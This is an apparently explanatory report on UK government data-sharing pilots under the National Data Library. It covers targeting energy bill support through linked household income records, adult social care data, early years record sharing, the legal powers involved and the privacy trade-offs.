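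Researchers have already used Zenith to retrain IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice. Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, said this had made IceNet more accurate, according to the University of Cambridge. The research involves the British Antarctic Survey and a Norwegian university, and is separate from the National Data Library.

### The data facility beside Isambard-AI

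In November 2025, the government announced a National AI Data Facility next to Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol. Keeping data near the computer could save researchers days of waiting for it to arrive. NCC, the research centre that hosts the supercomputer, says in *University of Bristol to develop new ‘British Library’ for the AI age* that the facility would store large, valuable datasets and make them available to researchers across the country. NCC mentions health data as a possible use but not Met Office data.

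NCC called the facility "multimillion-pound" but gave no exact budget or opening date. In January 2026, DSIT still wrote that Isambard-AI "will be linked" to it. It is unclear whether the facility has opened since.

### What the project has produced

As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have published any results from the weather project. It has not named any partners besides the Met Office, such as a council or business that would try the data. It also has not announced any computing time for the project on Zenith or any other machine. Global Government Forum still listed the project among the kickstarters in June but gave no details of its progress.

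The Met Office's release on Microsoft's platform does much of what the government described in January, since it makes forecasts easier to find and use with AI. But the Met Office presented the release as part of its partnership with Microsoft and did not mention the National Data Library. The Met Office also has a separate service for councils, the Local Authority Climate Service, which began as a commitment by the environment department, Defra. The University of Leeds has helped the Met Office collect case studies from council climate officers in England and Scotland who have used the service for long-term planning.

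## Joining household data to target help with energy bills

The energy project needs confidential records about people's earnings, benefits and energy use, whereas the legal and weather projects mostly use data that anyone can already read. A mistake in joining the confidential records could cost a family money.

DSIT started from the problem that officials can't easily tell which households need help with their bills. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, knows what each employee earns but has little reason to track who lives with whom. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) knows about households that claim benefits. Energy suppliers know how much gas and electricity a home uses, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) compiles figures for individual properties. None of them can tell that a particular household has two adults, one modest wage and a large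 heating bill.

DWP already receives payroll data about people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes. The gap therefore mostly concerns households that claim no benefits.

When energy prices rose sharply in 2022, the government helped everyone, at a cost of £44 billion. In *Billing me softly*, an analysis for the Resolution Foundation, a living standards think tank, Brewer, Clegg and Marshall (2026) blame this on the lack of any way to target help beyond benefit claimants.

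### What the benefits system misses

The main targeted scheme is the Warm Home Discount, which takes £150 off a household's electricity bill in winter. DWP tells suppliers which customers receive means-tested benefits, and the suppliers apply the discount. In 2024/25, 3.22 million households received it, 96% of them automatically, according to the UK government's July 2025 consultation paper *Information sharing for public service delivery*. The government has since extended the discount to nearly six million households.

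In March 2026, the Lords heard that automatic matching would continue to cover around 96% of eligible households in England and Wales (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the same rate applied to all six million, about 240,000 households would have to take a further step to get their £150.

Matching works well for people in DWP's records, but those records leave out many people who struggle with bills. Brewer and colleagues estimate that means-tested benefits reach only about a quarter of British households and miss most of the poorer half. Some people earn slightly too much to qualify, and others qualify but don't claim. In 2022-23, more than 15% of households in the second-poorest fifth could not afford to keep their homes warm.

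Adding more benefits to the list is of limited help because it also brings in richer households. According to the same analysis, including disability benefits would reach about 9% more of the households in the poorer half, but also about 10% more of those in the richer half.

A wider scheme covering everyone on means-tested benefits, disability benefits or the State Pension would still miss 22% of low-income households, according to *Helping households with energy costs this winter*, an October 2026 briefing by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that studies poverty. In the poorest tenth of the population, the charity expected 75% of the households covered and 65% of those missed to be under "fuel stress" in January 2027, so receiving a benefit is a poor guide to who is struggling with energy bills.

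### An income test, tried on three households

Brewer and colleagues propose keeping automatic help for people on means-tested benefits and adding an income test. A household would qualify if its highest earner had an income below £24,000 a year. They estimate this would reach about 40% of households, including 75% of those in the poorest four tenths.

These figures also show how many households the test would get wrong. The poorest four tenths are 40% of all households, so the poorer households it reaches make up:

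0.75 × 40% = 30% of all households

The other households it reaches, 10% of the total, are in the richer six tenths, and it misses another 10% in the poorest four tenths. Each group is roughly 2.8 million of about 28 million households.

Three invented households show how the rules differ. The last column shows an alternative, also tested in the analysis, that adds up everyone's income and adjusts for household size.

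| Household | Joint earnings | Means-tested benefit | Highest individual income under £24,000 | Total income under £30,000, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a lone parent earning £9,000 and receiving Universal Credit | £9,000 | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| B: a couple with one earner on £21,000, claiming nothing | £21,000 | Misses out | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| C: a couple who earn £23,000 each, claiming nothing | £46,000 | Misses out | Qualifies | Misses out |

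The government can't currently identify households like B. Household C qualifies under the individual test although it has more than twice B's income. A couple with two children and one wage of £25,000 would get nothing.

Brewer and colleagues call this "rough justice" and estimate how many people it would affect. About 1.8 million working-age couples with children would qualify under the total-income test, but 490,000 of them would lose out under the individual test. 71% of these are in the poorest fifth of households. The individual test would make 780,000 pensioner households newly eligible, about 630,000 of them in the richest 60% of households.

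The Resolution Foundation team still prefer the individual test, mainly because it is easier to run. Adults who share a home don't usually have to tell each other what they earn, even in the benefits system, and people make mistakes when adding up a whole household's income. The individual test is only slightly less accurate overall, reaching 75% of the poorest four tenths compared with 78% for the total-income test. The team suggest that a higher limit for families with children could reduce the unfairness.

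This argument is strongest if people have to fill in a form. If the government could link the records itself, it could add two partners' wages together without either telling the other anything. A successful data project would therefore weaken the case for a rule that favours household C over a poorer family.

A £2 billion scheme with the £24,000 limit would pay an average of £175 per household. It could instead pay about £220 to households whose highest income is under £18,000 and £85 to those whose highest income is between £18,000 and £24,000. Households B and C would then both get £85.

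### From a payslip to a discount

The government has not published a design for the project, but an automatic scheme based on income would need to do roughly the following.

#### Match people to addresses

The same flat might be "Flat 2, 14 Mill Lane" in a tax record and "14B Mill Lane" on an energy bill. Software can link the two records by assigning each address its unique property reference number (UPRN), a code that identifies one property. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero already does this for the National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework (NEED), a research database about homes and their energy use, as the department's *Domestic NEED 2025 Annex C* (2025) explains.

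On the day DSIT announced the test projects, an MP asked whether DESNZ had considered adding benefit and income data to that database, according to Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2026). The MP followed up in February, and the energy minister, Martin McCluskey, pointed to the kickstarter project in his answer, which Parallel Parliament also republished.

A reference number can't correct an out-of-date address. Someone who moved last year may still appear in HMRC's records at their old home, and a 25-year-old who has moved out may still appear at their parents' address. Brewer and colleagues say that errors in HMRC's addresses would limit how accurately anyone could check incomes, and that the government probably couldn't fix them within months.

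Small error rates add up when a home has several adults. Suppose HMRC has the right address for 95% of people, an invented figure, and the errors are independent. The chance of placing every adult in a home correctly is:

- two adults: 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%
- three adults: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

The effect of an error depends on whom the records wrongly include or leave out. If a former tenant who earns £40,000 still appears at household B's address, the couple lose their discount. If the records leave out one partner in household C, the result under the individual test doesn't change, because the other still earns £23,000. Under the total-income test, a missing partner can matter. A couple without children who earn £18,000 each should not qualify, but if the records show only one of them, they would be assessed as a single person on £18,000 and would qualify, even after the adjustment for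 size.

#### Decide who belongs to the household

Benefits rules usually treat a couple and their dependent children as one unit, so an adult son living with his parents counts separately. But the family shares one electricity meter, so a discount on the bill helps everyone in the house. The Resolution Foundation team therefore want to assess the whole household.

In some shared houses, several households use one meter. The team would let all of them benefit if any one qualified, as already happens with the Warm Home Discount.

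#### Work out the income

HMRC receives frequent reports of wages and pensions through the payroll system. These reports leave out income from self-employment, rent, savings and dividends, which people declare later on a tax return. A plumber with a £10,000 part-time job and £30,000 from private customers would appear in the payroll data as earning £10,000.

Waiting for complete figures would also mean using old ones. A scheme starting in early 2027 would have to use tax returns for 2024-25, so someone who has since lost their job would look better off than they are.

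Brewer and colleagues suggest using the three months before the scheme starts. The quarterly limit would be £24,000 ÷ 4 = £6,000. The earner in household B normally makes £21,000 ÷ 4 = £5,250 in that time, but £1,000 of overtime before Christmas would raise that to £6,250, and the couple would lose the discount for the winter.

#### Apply the rule

This is the easiest part for a computer because it only compares two numbers, so errors mostly come from the earlier steps or a badly chosen rule. An exact limit is also harsh on people just above it, since a household would lose its whole discount after a pay rise from £23,900 to £24,100.

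#### Tell the supplier

The supplier needs to know which accounts should get the discount but does not need to know anyone's income. It still has to find the right account, which may be in the name of a former partner or landlord, or with a company the household has since left.

Some households are hard to help even when every record is correct. Those with older prepayment meters might have to act themselves to get a lower price. A discount on the energy bill can't reach tenants who pay for energy through their rent, or homes on heat networks, which supply several buildings from a shared source.

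#### Asking people to declare their income

Because of these problems, Brewer and colleagues did not expect automatic enrolment to be ready for the winter of 2026–27. They proposed that people who don't receive benefits should declare online that nobody in their home earns more than the limit, and that HMRC should check later. This would avoid most of the data linking at the start. But fewer people would get help, because they would have to hear about the scheme first. There would also be more fraud and error, and HMRC could not check tax returns until at least a year after the scheme ended.

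### Income and the cost of heating a home

Someone earning £21,000 may manage their energy bills in a new flat but struggle in a draughty farmhouse with oil heating. *Energy bills are about to spike*, a March 2026 article by Energy Systems Catapult, a research organisation that has worked on targeting energy support, calls benefits data a "rough, but imprecise proxy" for what people need. It argues for using health data as well.

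The kickstarter is meant to include energy use, which could help, but low use is hard to interpret. It might mean that a home is well insulated or that the people in it can't afford to turn the heating on. Knowing the property's size, age and insulation would help to tell which.

### What the law allows

Part 5 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 contains the main information-sharing powers for this work. These powers allow public bodies to share data but do not require them to.

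- **Section 35** lets listed public bodies share personal information with each other for an approved objective. Helping people in fuel poverty is one such objective.
- **Section 36** lets listed public bodies give information to gas and electricity suppliers, but only for schemes named in the section.
- **Section 37** lets suppliers give customer data to the government.

The Act defines fuel poverty by comparing a household's yearly income with the cost of keeping its home reasonably warm.

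#### The 2026 regulations

The government changed these powers through *The Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026*, which apply in England, Wales and Scotland. The draft text makes three changes.

It adds energy debt relief to the schemes in section 36. The energy regulator, Ofgem, plans a scheme to clear between £500 million and £1 billion of debt that customers have built up since the 2022 crisis, and DWP needs a legal route to tell suppliers who qualifies. The first phase will identify people with low incomes through means-tested benefits, the kind of data the government already uses.

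The regulations also add DSIT to the bodies that can share data under section 35 to help people in fuel poverty, which is the change that matters most for the kickstarter. When the Lords debated the regulations on 2 September 2026, Baroness Lloyd said this change would support the project by helping the government identify households in fuel poverty, according to Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026). She added that the government would deal separately with any amendments needed because DSIT's data work was moving to DCMS.

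The remaining change adds DESNZ to the same list, which the government had forgotten to do when it created the department in 2023.

Parliament approved the regulations within a week of that debate, the Lords on 7 September and the Commons the next day (UK Parliament, *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026 Work package*, 2026). They came into force on 18 September.

#### What the public consultation covered

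DSIT consulted from July to September 2025 on the debt relief change and on a new power to share data about school-related benefits such as free school meals. It received 42 responses. Respondents welcomed the debt relief change but wanted strong privacy protection, according to DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The public consultation did not propose giving DSIT access to fuel poverty data, so the responses show little about public opinion of the part of the regulations that supports the kickstarter. DSIT met the Act's requirements by consulting HMRC, the Information Commissioner and the devolved governments about this change.

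DSIT had planned to put the draft before Parliament in January 2026 and have the powers in place by spring. It had also promised to reply to the consultation within 12 weeks. In May, eight months after the consultation closed, the minister Ian Murray said only that a reply would come "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). The draft reached Parliament on 6 July.

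#### A possible gap at the last step

The regulations may not be enough for a new discount based on income. DSIT, HMRC and DWP can now work together to identify household B under section 35, but telling B's supplier falls under section 36, which covers only the schemes it names. The newly added schemes are for customers who owe their supplier money, and household B may have paid every bill on time.

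The government could perhaps run a new discount through a scheme already on the list. Otherwise, it could ask Parliament to approve more regulations. Brewer and colleagues believe the government could use HMRC data for energy support without a new Act.

### The privacy case against linking

In the March debate, Earl Russell urged the government to share data beyond DWP, including with HMRC and health agencies (Parallel Parliament, *Warm Home Discount (England and Wales) Regulations 2026 Debate*, 2026). There are also good reasons for caution.

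The main issue is scale. The Warm Home Discount uses information about people who have applied for a benefit. For a fully automatic income test, the government would have to check the earnings of almost every adult in the country, including the majority who would get nothing. Neither partner in household C has asked the government for help, but it would have to link their records to find out whether they qualify.

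Whether a household gets the discount can also reveal something about its members' incomes. If four friends share a house and the discount doesn't arrive, they can infer that at least one of them earns over £24,000. A supplier that sees the discount learns that everyone in the home probably has a modest income. Ipsos found strong opposition among the people it interviewed to private companies having access to government data, but it did not ask them about this scheme.

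A linked record of household income would also have many other uses. Murray said in February that the government would explore using the data in energy support "and other support schemes", as Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection* (2026) reports. In City A.M.'s *Citizens Advice calls for better use of personal data*, an interviewee suggested using income data to target help with water, broadband and council tax. Each use might be worthwhile, but together they would turn a project about heating into a general register of household incomes.

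#### The government's answers

The government's main answer is that data protection law still applies. The Digital Economy Act does not authorise any sharing that would break that law. Public bodies must have a specific and legitimate purpose and be open about what they do with the data. They can't use the fuel poverty objective to set someone's water bill, for example. A new purpose under section 35 would need its own objective, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve it.

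The UK government said in its consultation paper that bodies using these powers must follow a code of practice and assess the privacy risks before sharing data. For the school benefits proposal, it promised a business case, a written agreement and a security plan, and said the bodies would share as little data as possible and delete it once they no longer needed it. A public register lists agreements made under the powers, so if bodies are sharing personal data for the kickstarter under section 35, their agreement should appear there.

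The legal basis would normally be that the work is a public task, so the government doesn't need people's consent. People can object under data protection law, but this right is weaker than the right to opt out that many of Ipsos's participants wanted.

The Westminster Brief's *Warm Home Discount (England and Wales) Regulations 2026*, a record of the March debate, describes another protection, which lets ministers tell suppliers to give matched customers more information about the scheme, including about automated decisions. This helps people who get the discount, but anyone the software wrongly left out would not receive the information and might never learn of the mistake.

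These rules are better at preventing careless or secret use of data than at settling whether the government should check everyone's income at all. The check could be less intrusive if HMRC reported only whether income at each address was above or below a threshold, and suppliers received only a list of accounts to discount. No body other than HMRC would then need to hold a file of household incomes. The government has not said whether it plans to do this.

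### Whether the pilot ran

Work on the project began in September 2025, according to the answer Murray gave on 4 February 2026. He said officials were carrying out a three-month discovery and intended to start a pilot in the spring, "depending on the solutions identified". After testing, departments would look at how to use the data in support schemes.

As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have confirmed that a pilot took place or published any findings from the discovery. On 7 July, McCluskey told MPs that his department was working with others on the kickstarter "to test how public sector data could be better joined up", according to Westminster Brief's *Essential Energy Guarantee* (2026). His statement gave little sign of progress since January.

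In a letter that month, Murray called the project the "Household Income Kickstarter", according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence to Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), a summary on a website about Parliament. The name suggests that the team was focusing on income, the hardest of a household's circumstances to establish.

The law may explain some of the delay. DSIT could not use the fuel poverty objective until 18 September, so it could not have relied on that power to handle people's records in a spring pilot. A small test might have used other legal powers, or made-up records that needed none. A test with made-up records could show whether the software worked, but measuring how often HMRC has the wrong address would require real ones.

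### The £100 payment for winter 2026–27

The government is using a much simpler method to help with bills this winter. HM Treasury announced on 24 November that up to 20 million households in England will each get £100 (*20 million households to receive £100 payment*, 2026). The main condition is that the home is in council tax band A, B, C or D, the four lowest of eight bands based on property values. Councils will begin paying on 4 January 2027. They expect to pay 13 million households automatically, using bank details they hold for direct debits, and will contact the others.

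Households A, B and C would all get £100 if their homes were in those bands. So would a well-paid person in a small flat, while a pensioner with little income in a large house could miss out. If all 20 million households are paid, it will cost £2 billion, the same as the scheme that Brewer and colleagues designed for the whole of Great Britain, which would give an average of £175 to far fewer homes.

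The payment alone does not show that the data project failed. The government had never promised to have the linked data ready for this winter. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), in January 2026 the government turned down MPs' request for an energy data-sharing taskforce with a deadline of winter 2026–27 and said it would continue through existing channels. Councils also already had the records needed for a payment based on tax bands.

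Ministers might have chosen a broad payment even with perfect income data. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation wanted every household to get some help this winter, with more for those in greatest need, because high bills were affecting people with incomes well above the lowest.

Councils will also share £100 million to help vulnerable people who do not get the main payment, such as large families and pensioners in homes that are expensive to heat. Each council will set its own rules and have to find these households largely from its own records, which do not normally include the earnings of people who claim no benefits.

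## Joining up services for health, social care and early childhood

The energy project would join records to decide who gets money. People who are ill, need care or have young children also use public services that each keep their own records. Three of the government's test projects deal with the gaps between these records, but they involve very different amounts of personal information.

| Project | What it offers | Personal records shared between services | Position in December 2026 |
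|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related paperwork | Advice sent to patients by text message | None mentioned in the test | GDS has tested a prototype, and data sharing is still an idea |
| Adult social care | Local figures for councils and care providers | None | A beta service is in use |
| Early Years Kickstarter | Perhaps a fuller picture of a child for the professionals involved | Essential | The team is exploring options |

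### Nine working days of paperwork

DSIT gave no source for its claim that people with long-term conditions and disabilities spend nine working days a year on health-related admin. The Government Digital Service's blog post *Helping people with health and work* (2026), published a week earlier, gives a source and puts the figure at "up to" nine days.

The source is an academic survey. Martin, Delaney and Doyle (2022), in *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality*, asked 2,243 UK adults in July 2021 how much time they spent on ten kinds of admin. Health admin included booking appointments, finding a doctor, filling in forms and applying for health-related benefits. The 958 people who had done any of it spent an average of 11.9 minutes a day. GDS did not show its calculation, but this average produces the same answer if a working day is eight hours:

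11.9 minutes × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 72 hours, or about 9 days

If GDS used that average, DSIT described the wrong group. The 958 people had all done some health admin, but they included healthy people who had booked a single appointment.

The average among people who did health admin is also a poor basis for a yearly total, because the researchers asked some participants about the past month and others only about the previous day. A 30-minute call to a clinic once a month takes 6 hours a year, but if someone made that call yesterday, multiplying it by 365 gives 182 hours. The average for the whole sample, including people who did no health admin, avoids this problem. It was 5.1 minutes a day, or about four working days a year.

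The true figure for people with long-term conditions could still be high. Among people who did health admin, those who rated their physical or mental health as bad spent about seven minutes a day more on it than the others did.

GDS also valued the lost time at £4.3 billion "in work time", without explaining how. The survey measured time spent on admin, which people can do outside working hours.

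An experiment in the same study is better evidence for the project. Martin and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to claim a one-off government payment, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.6 when the claim needed only a short form, and about 3.7 when they had to post a ten-page form and attend an appointment. An unpleasant phone call with an official also made people less likely to claim, and the effect was roughly twice as large for people in poor health. The choices were hypothetical, but they support DSIT's claim that people miss out on help because it is hard to get.

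Better data sharing would not remove all of this work. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found that one in five people who had used the NHS in the past year had received an invitation to an appointment after its date, a problem the NHS could fix without records from other organisations.

### A text message after a fit note

The project is mainly about helping people stay in work. When the Government Digital Service (GDS) began studying the problem in 2025, 2.8 million people were out of the workforce because of long-term sickness, 675,000 more than in 2019. GDS's *Making services work together* (2025) reports that someone with a health condition or disability may need more than 40 services from nine organisations. These services include Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit from the Department for Work and Pensions), council tax reductions, Blue Badge parking permits and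 NHS talking therapies.

Many of these services ask for the same information. For example, a council deciding whether to issue a Blue Badge may need information about a person's ability to walk that DWP has already collected for a PIP claim. DSIT has not said which records the project would connect.

Joining up records would not change each service's rules. GDS listed the disabled bus pass as a way of getting to work, but a reader replied that theirs was valid only after 9am on weekdays.

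GDS built an online tool that gathered advice for employed people who might struggle to stay in their jobs. It tested the tool in South Tyneside, where patients who got a fit note from a physiotherapist at their GP practice also received a text message with a link to the tool. A fit note tells an employer how a health problem affects someone's ability to work. Volunteers from the National Rheumatoid Arthritis Society also tried the tool.

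People spent most of their time on the pages about fit notes, sick pay and returning to work. Government Digital Service staff concluded that the message made people more aware of the support available, and that plain language and good timing mattered. They did not say how many people took part or whether anyone stayed in work as a result.

GDS described no exchange of records in the test. The physiotherapist's decision triggered the message, and patients still had to apply to each service themselves. This is a simple way to help people find support, but the test did not examine the idea DSIT announced a week later, that combining datasets could stop people having to repeat themselves. GDS listed better data sharing and use of the NHS app as next steps.

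A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026) describes this health and work research as a completed discovery that helped inform a new unit for joining up services across the public sector. The government does not appear to have published any results from the project since January.

### Get Adult Social Care Data

Adult social care is help with daily tasks such as washing, dressing and eating for people who are older, ill or disabled. Councils in England arrange much of it but mostly buy it from independent care homes and home care companies. A company deciding whether to open a care home needs to know what the council plans to buy, and the council needs to know how many beds are empty.

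DSIT said in January 2026 that it would test whether a new digital service could bring this information together. It did not name the service, but the description matches Get Adult Social Care Data, which the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) was already building. DHSC's prototype passed a government assessment in September 2024. By December 2025, VODG, a group representing voluntary care organisations, was advertising the service to its members in *Get the Insights you Need to Plan and Grow Your Care Services* (2025).

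The service covers England and is free. In guidance dated two days after DSIT's announcement, DHSC (2026) listed what users can find:

- the location of care providers, and the number of beds and how full they are
- the number of adults receiving care at home, and figures on unpaid care
- council funding for social care
- local population figures, including age, disability and dementia
- each council's statement of the care it expects to need and buy

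It leaves out the quality of care, what happens to the people who receive it, hospital discharges and the workforce. The missing staff figures are a serious gap for anyone trying to match services to demand, because a home with empty beds can't take more people if it has no one to look after them.

#### Who can see the figures

Only council officers and care providers registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator, can use the service. At first, one senior person at each provider, its "nominated individual", had access. In June 2026, DHSC started inviting registered managers as well, according to the Care Provider Alliance's *Find out what care services your community needs the most*.

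That is narrower than the original plan. DHSC's description of the 2024 assessment, published in March (DHSC, 2026), listed academic researchers among the main users, and DSIT also mentioned them in January, but researchers can't currently get an account.

The service holds no records about people who receive care. DHSC's *Our privacy notice* (2026) covers account holders' personal data, such as their names, email addresses and employers. Users sign in through GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared sign-in system, and DHSC deletes accounts that nobody has used for more than a year.

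Most of the remaining rules protect businesses. DHSC's *Terms of use* (2026) describes three labels. Anyone can share data marked as published, and providers can use their own data however they like. The third label covers figures that users must keep inside their organisation and must not enter into public AI tools that might train on them. DHSC will withdraw access from anyone who shares these figures on purpose.

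A simple case shows why an average might need protection. Suppose an area has two care homes of the same size, and the service shows that 80% of beds there are full. The manager of one home knows that hers is 90% full, so the other must be 70% full:

(90% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 80%

A rival could use that to attract staff or undercut the home's prices. DHSC's terms do not explain what the service shows for areas this small.

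#### Whether anyone uses it

DHSC still described the service as a beta in August 2026. The only published evidence of its value appears to be in the Care Provider Alliance's notice, which reports that 91% of existing users surveyed found it improved their access to information. The notice does not give the number of respondents, who had joined before the June invitations and were probably keener than most users.

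By the time of the 2024 assessment, the team had spoken to 80 users and tried using a language model to write short summaries of what the data showed. The panel was impressed but pointed out that nobody had tested the prototype with disabled users. It also warned that people might not discover a service they did not have to use. DHSC's guidance for the current service does not mention AI summaries.

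#### Why averages can't find someone a bed

Suppose a council area has 1,000 care home beds and 900 are full. Without knowing residents' names, the council can see that about 100 beds are free and, if dementia is becoming more common locally, ask providers to prepare for it.

Suppose a hospital social worker has to find a care home place for an 84-year-old man with dementia. She needs to know which home has a free bed today, whether the staff can manage someone who wanders at night, and whether his wife can get there by bus. She can't learn any of this from an average for the area. She also needs to see his records, and the home will need some of them before it can accept him.

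DHSC has more detailed data, but it is for analysts. Its statistics on people whom councils assess or arrange care for come from individual records. NHS England replaces the details that identify people before analysts see the records in a secure system, according to a DHSC transparency statement. Analysts can use the records to study how long people receive care, for example, but the social worker could not use them to look up her patient.

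Avoiding individual records probably helped DHSC launch a service within weeks of DSIT's announcement. Without them, however, the service can improve planning but can't spare a family from explaining the same problem to a hospital, a council and a care home.

### The Early Years Kickstarter

The government added a sixth project on 5 June 2026, with Leeds City Council, the London Borough of Hammersmith and Fulham, and councils in the Liverpool City Region. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Faster support for children to get school ready* says the project will explore how to connect information from health visitors, nurseries and other services for young children. Health visitors are nurses or midwives with extra training who check on the health and development of children under five.

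DSIT said 32% of children start school without the basic skills they need, and 48% of those eligible for free school meals. The figures come from an assessment of skills such as speaking, counting and getting on with others. Teachers complete it at the end of reception, the first year of school in England, so the children have already been at school for most of a year. The Institute for Government (2026), a think tank, reports that only 44% of boys from low-income families reached the expected level in 2024–25.

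The government wants 75% of all children to reach that level by 2028, up from 67.7%, which is about two more children in a class of 30.

The project began by inviting parents, health visitors, nursery staff and councils to sign up to describe where information goes missing, according to the Institute of Health Visiting's *iHV helps shape new early years data policy at ministerial roundtable* (2026). As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have published what they said, chosen a design or begun sharing children's records through the project.

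#### One child and two sets of notes

Maryam is an invented two-year-old in Leeds. At a routine check, her health visitor notices that she says very few words. Her mother says she talks more at home, so the health visitor makes a note to check again in three months. At nursery, a staff member notices that Maryam points at things instead of asking for them. He thinks she is shy and writes this in the nursery's own records.

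Each of them could reasonably decide to wait. If they saw both notes, they would have a stronger reason to arrange a hearing test and refer her to a speech and language therapist.

| Information | Who has it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The health visitor's note on her speech | Local health service | The nursery and the therapist |
| The nursery's note on how she communicates | Nursery | The health visitor and the therapist |
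| Her hearing test result | Hearing clinic | The health visitor and the therapist |
| Details that confirm she is the same child | All of them | All of them |
| Her mother's past treatment for depression | GP and health visitor | No one else |

Her mother could relay information between professionals herself, as many families already do. A senior official at Leeds City Council said families are often frustrated by having to repeat their child's story or piece together the information for professionals.

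The last row is the hardest part of the design. A health visitor's notes cover the whole family, so giving the nursery the full record would show it far more than it needs. Sending one agreed note about Maryam's speech would be safer, but someone would have to decide what belongs in it. DSIT has promised that only "necessary services" will get detailed data, but has not said which parts of a record each service would see.

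#### What would make the sharing lawful

Health workers have a duty of confidentiality as well as duties under data protection law. They can usually share relevant information with others who are treating the same patient, which would cover the speech therapist. The nursery isn't treating Maryam and may be a private business, so the health visitor would normally ask her mother before sharing information with it.

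Section 4 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* might change this. It creates a duty to share information about a child for safeguarding and welfare purposes, whereas the powers behind the energy project allow sharing but do not require it. The duty could help where staff hold back information because they fear the risks, a problem senior officials described to Global Government Forum.

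A speech delay is not a sign of abuse, so it is less obvious that the duty covers Maryam. But "welfare" is a broad word, and the Department for Education (2024) told parents that sharing would help children receive support earlier. A cautious health visitor might wait for the official guidance, which the UK government planned to issue in autumn 2026.

The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* became law on 29 April, but a version updated to 1 September still contained provisions that had not taken effect. It is unclear whether the duty was one of them. DSIT has not said which legal basis the kickstarter would use.

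#### A number for every child

The health visitor's system identifies Maryam by her NHS number. The nursery has only her name, which it spells "Mariam", her date of birth and her address. Someone has to confirm that the two notes are about the same girl.

The Act also provides for a "single unique identifier", a number for each child that all children's services would use. The Department for Education has been testing the NHS number for this purpose since April 2025, starting with children's social care in Wigan. The test covered the rules and technology for connecting the council to the NHS system that supplies the numbers. The department then asked more than 400 professionals what information they need to protect children.

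The department planned larger pilots from April 2026, in which a program would look up a child's number automatically. Staff would investigate if the program could not find a match with enough confidence. The department has not published the results. In July, *The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* (Davison and Sinclair, 2026) still described the number as part of an initial pilot.

A person sometimes needs to check whether records match, especially for twins, who have the same surname, birthday and address and often have similar first names. A program that accepted any close match could put Maryam's speech delay on her twin's record, while one that required an exact match would reject a record that spelled her name "Mariam". The department can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, or it can pay staff to check the doubtful cases.

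#### The government's plan for common records

The government's data team sees this as one example of a wider problem. In September 2026, Durkee and colleagues used the Early Years Kickstarter to explain their work on foundational data, the basic facts that many services share. They want "reference spines", which are shared ways to confirm that two organisations are referring to the same person, organisation or place.

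The three spines are at different stages. Places already have unique property reference numbers, but public bodies do not use them consistently. There is no widely adopted number for organisations, so a nursery might appear under different names in council, tax and inspection records. For people, the team has released an early version of a Person Data Standard for comment. A standard can get all services to record dates of birth in the same way, but it doesn't give Maryam's health visitor permission to read the nursery's notes.

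Durkee and colleagues favour a federated approach, like the rest of the library programme, and acknowledge that it faces the same incentive problem. Their findings will feed into the Strategic Data Roadmap, which had been delayed from April to autumn. The government does not appear to have published it by early December.

#### What could go wrong

The Institute of Health Visiting and the National Children's Bureau's *NCB welcomes the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* both support better information sharing. Health visitors work with many struggling families and know how often information gets lost. They also depend on parents' trust. A mother who thinks everything she says will reach the nursery or social workers may stop mentioning her depression, and the health visitor would know less than before.

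Children's records raise problems that energy bills don't. Maryam is too young to consent to sharing hers, and a note about her speech written when she was two could stay on her record throughout school, even after her speech has caught up. Sharing an address can be dangerous if a parent has fled a violent partner who still has contact with the nursery. The project will need a way to hide some details, remove old ones and let parents correct mistakes. DSIT has promised "robust safeguards" but has not yet described them.

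DSIT also suggested that the project could lead to a new collection of early years data on the National Data Library website. This would be a different product, containing no personal records. Neighbourhood totals could help Leeds decide where to place speech therapists without disclosing Maryam's records.

Councils would have to improve their data first. Most find their early years data fragmented and incomplete, according to Nesta's *The importance of data for improving early years outcomes*. The International Journal of Population Data Science's *Can linked data shape local early years policy?* describes interviews with 15 people who plan or run local services for young children. They liked the idea of linked data but said a lack of time, poor data and workplace culture could stop them using it.

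Even perfect records would remove only one obstacle. A research review in the Local Government Association's *Achieving the best start in life* lists fragmented services alongside poverty, childcare quality and staff shortages. If the speech therapist has a six-month waiting list, sharing notes would get Maryam onto it sooner but would not shorten the list.

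## The public website and the change of department

On 5 June 2026, DSIT announced the early years project and renamed data.gov.uk the National Data Library. The website, which the government launched in 2010, is a catalogue of open data and has little to do with the project. O'Malley pointed out that day that health visitors and nurseries will not log in to it to exchange notes about a child, and that any system for that would be separate.

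The UK government page about the library's advisory group gives June 2025 as the launch date, but Global Government Forum reported the launch on 11 June 2026, and the redesign began only in 2026. The earlier date may come from confusion with the programme's funding, which the government announced in June 2025.

### How a dataset gets into the catalogue

The website links to data held by the organisations that publish it. Publishers can add entries by hand, but about 80% arrive automatically through harvesters. That figure comes from *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026), an account of the website's repairs by two members of its team.

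Suppose Leeds City Council publishes hourly air quality readings:

1. The council puts the file on its own website and adds an entry to its data catalogue, with a title, a description, a licence and a link to the file.
2. A harvester visits the council's catalogue and copies the entry, but not the readings.
3. CKAN, the open-source software behind the directory, stores the copy.
4. Someone searches the library for "air quality Leeds", and the search engine compares those words with the entries it holds.
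5. The user follows the link and downloads the file from the council.

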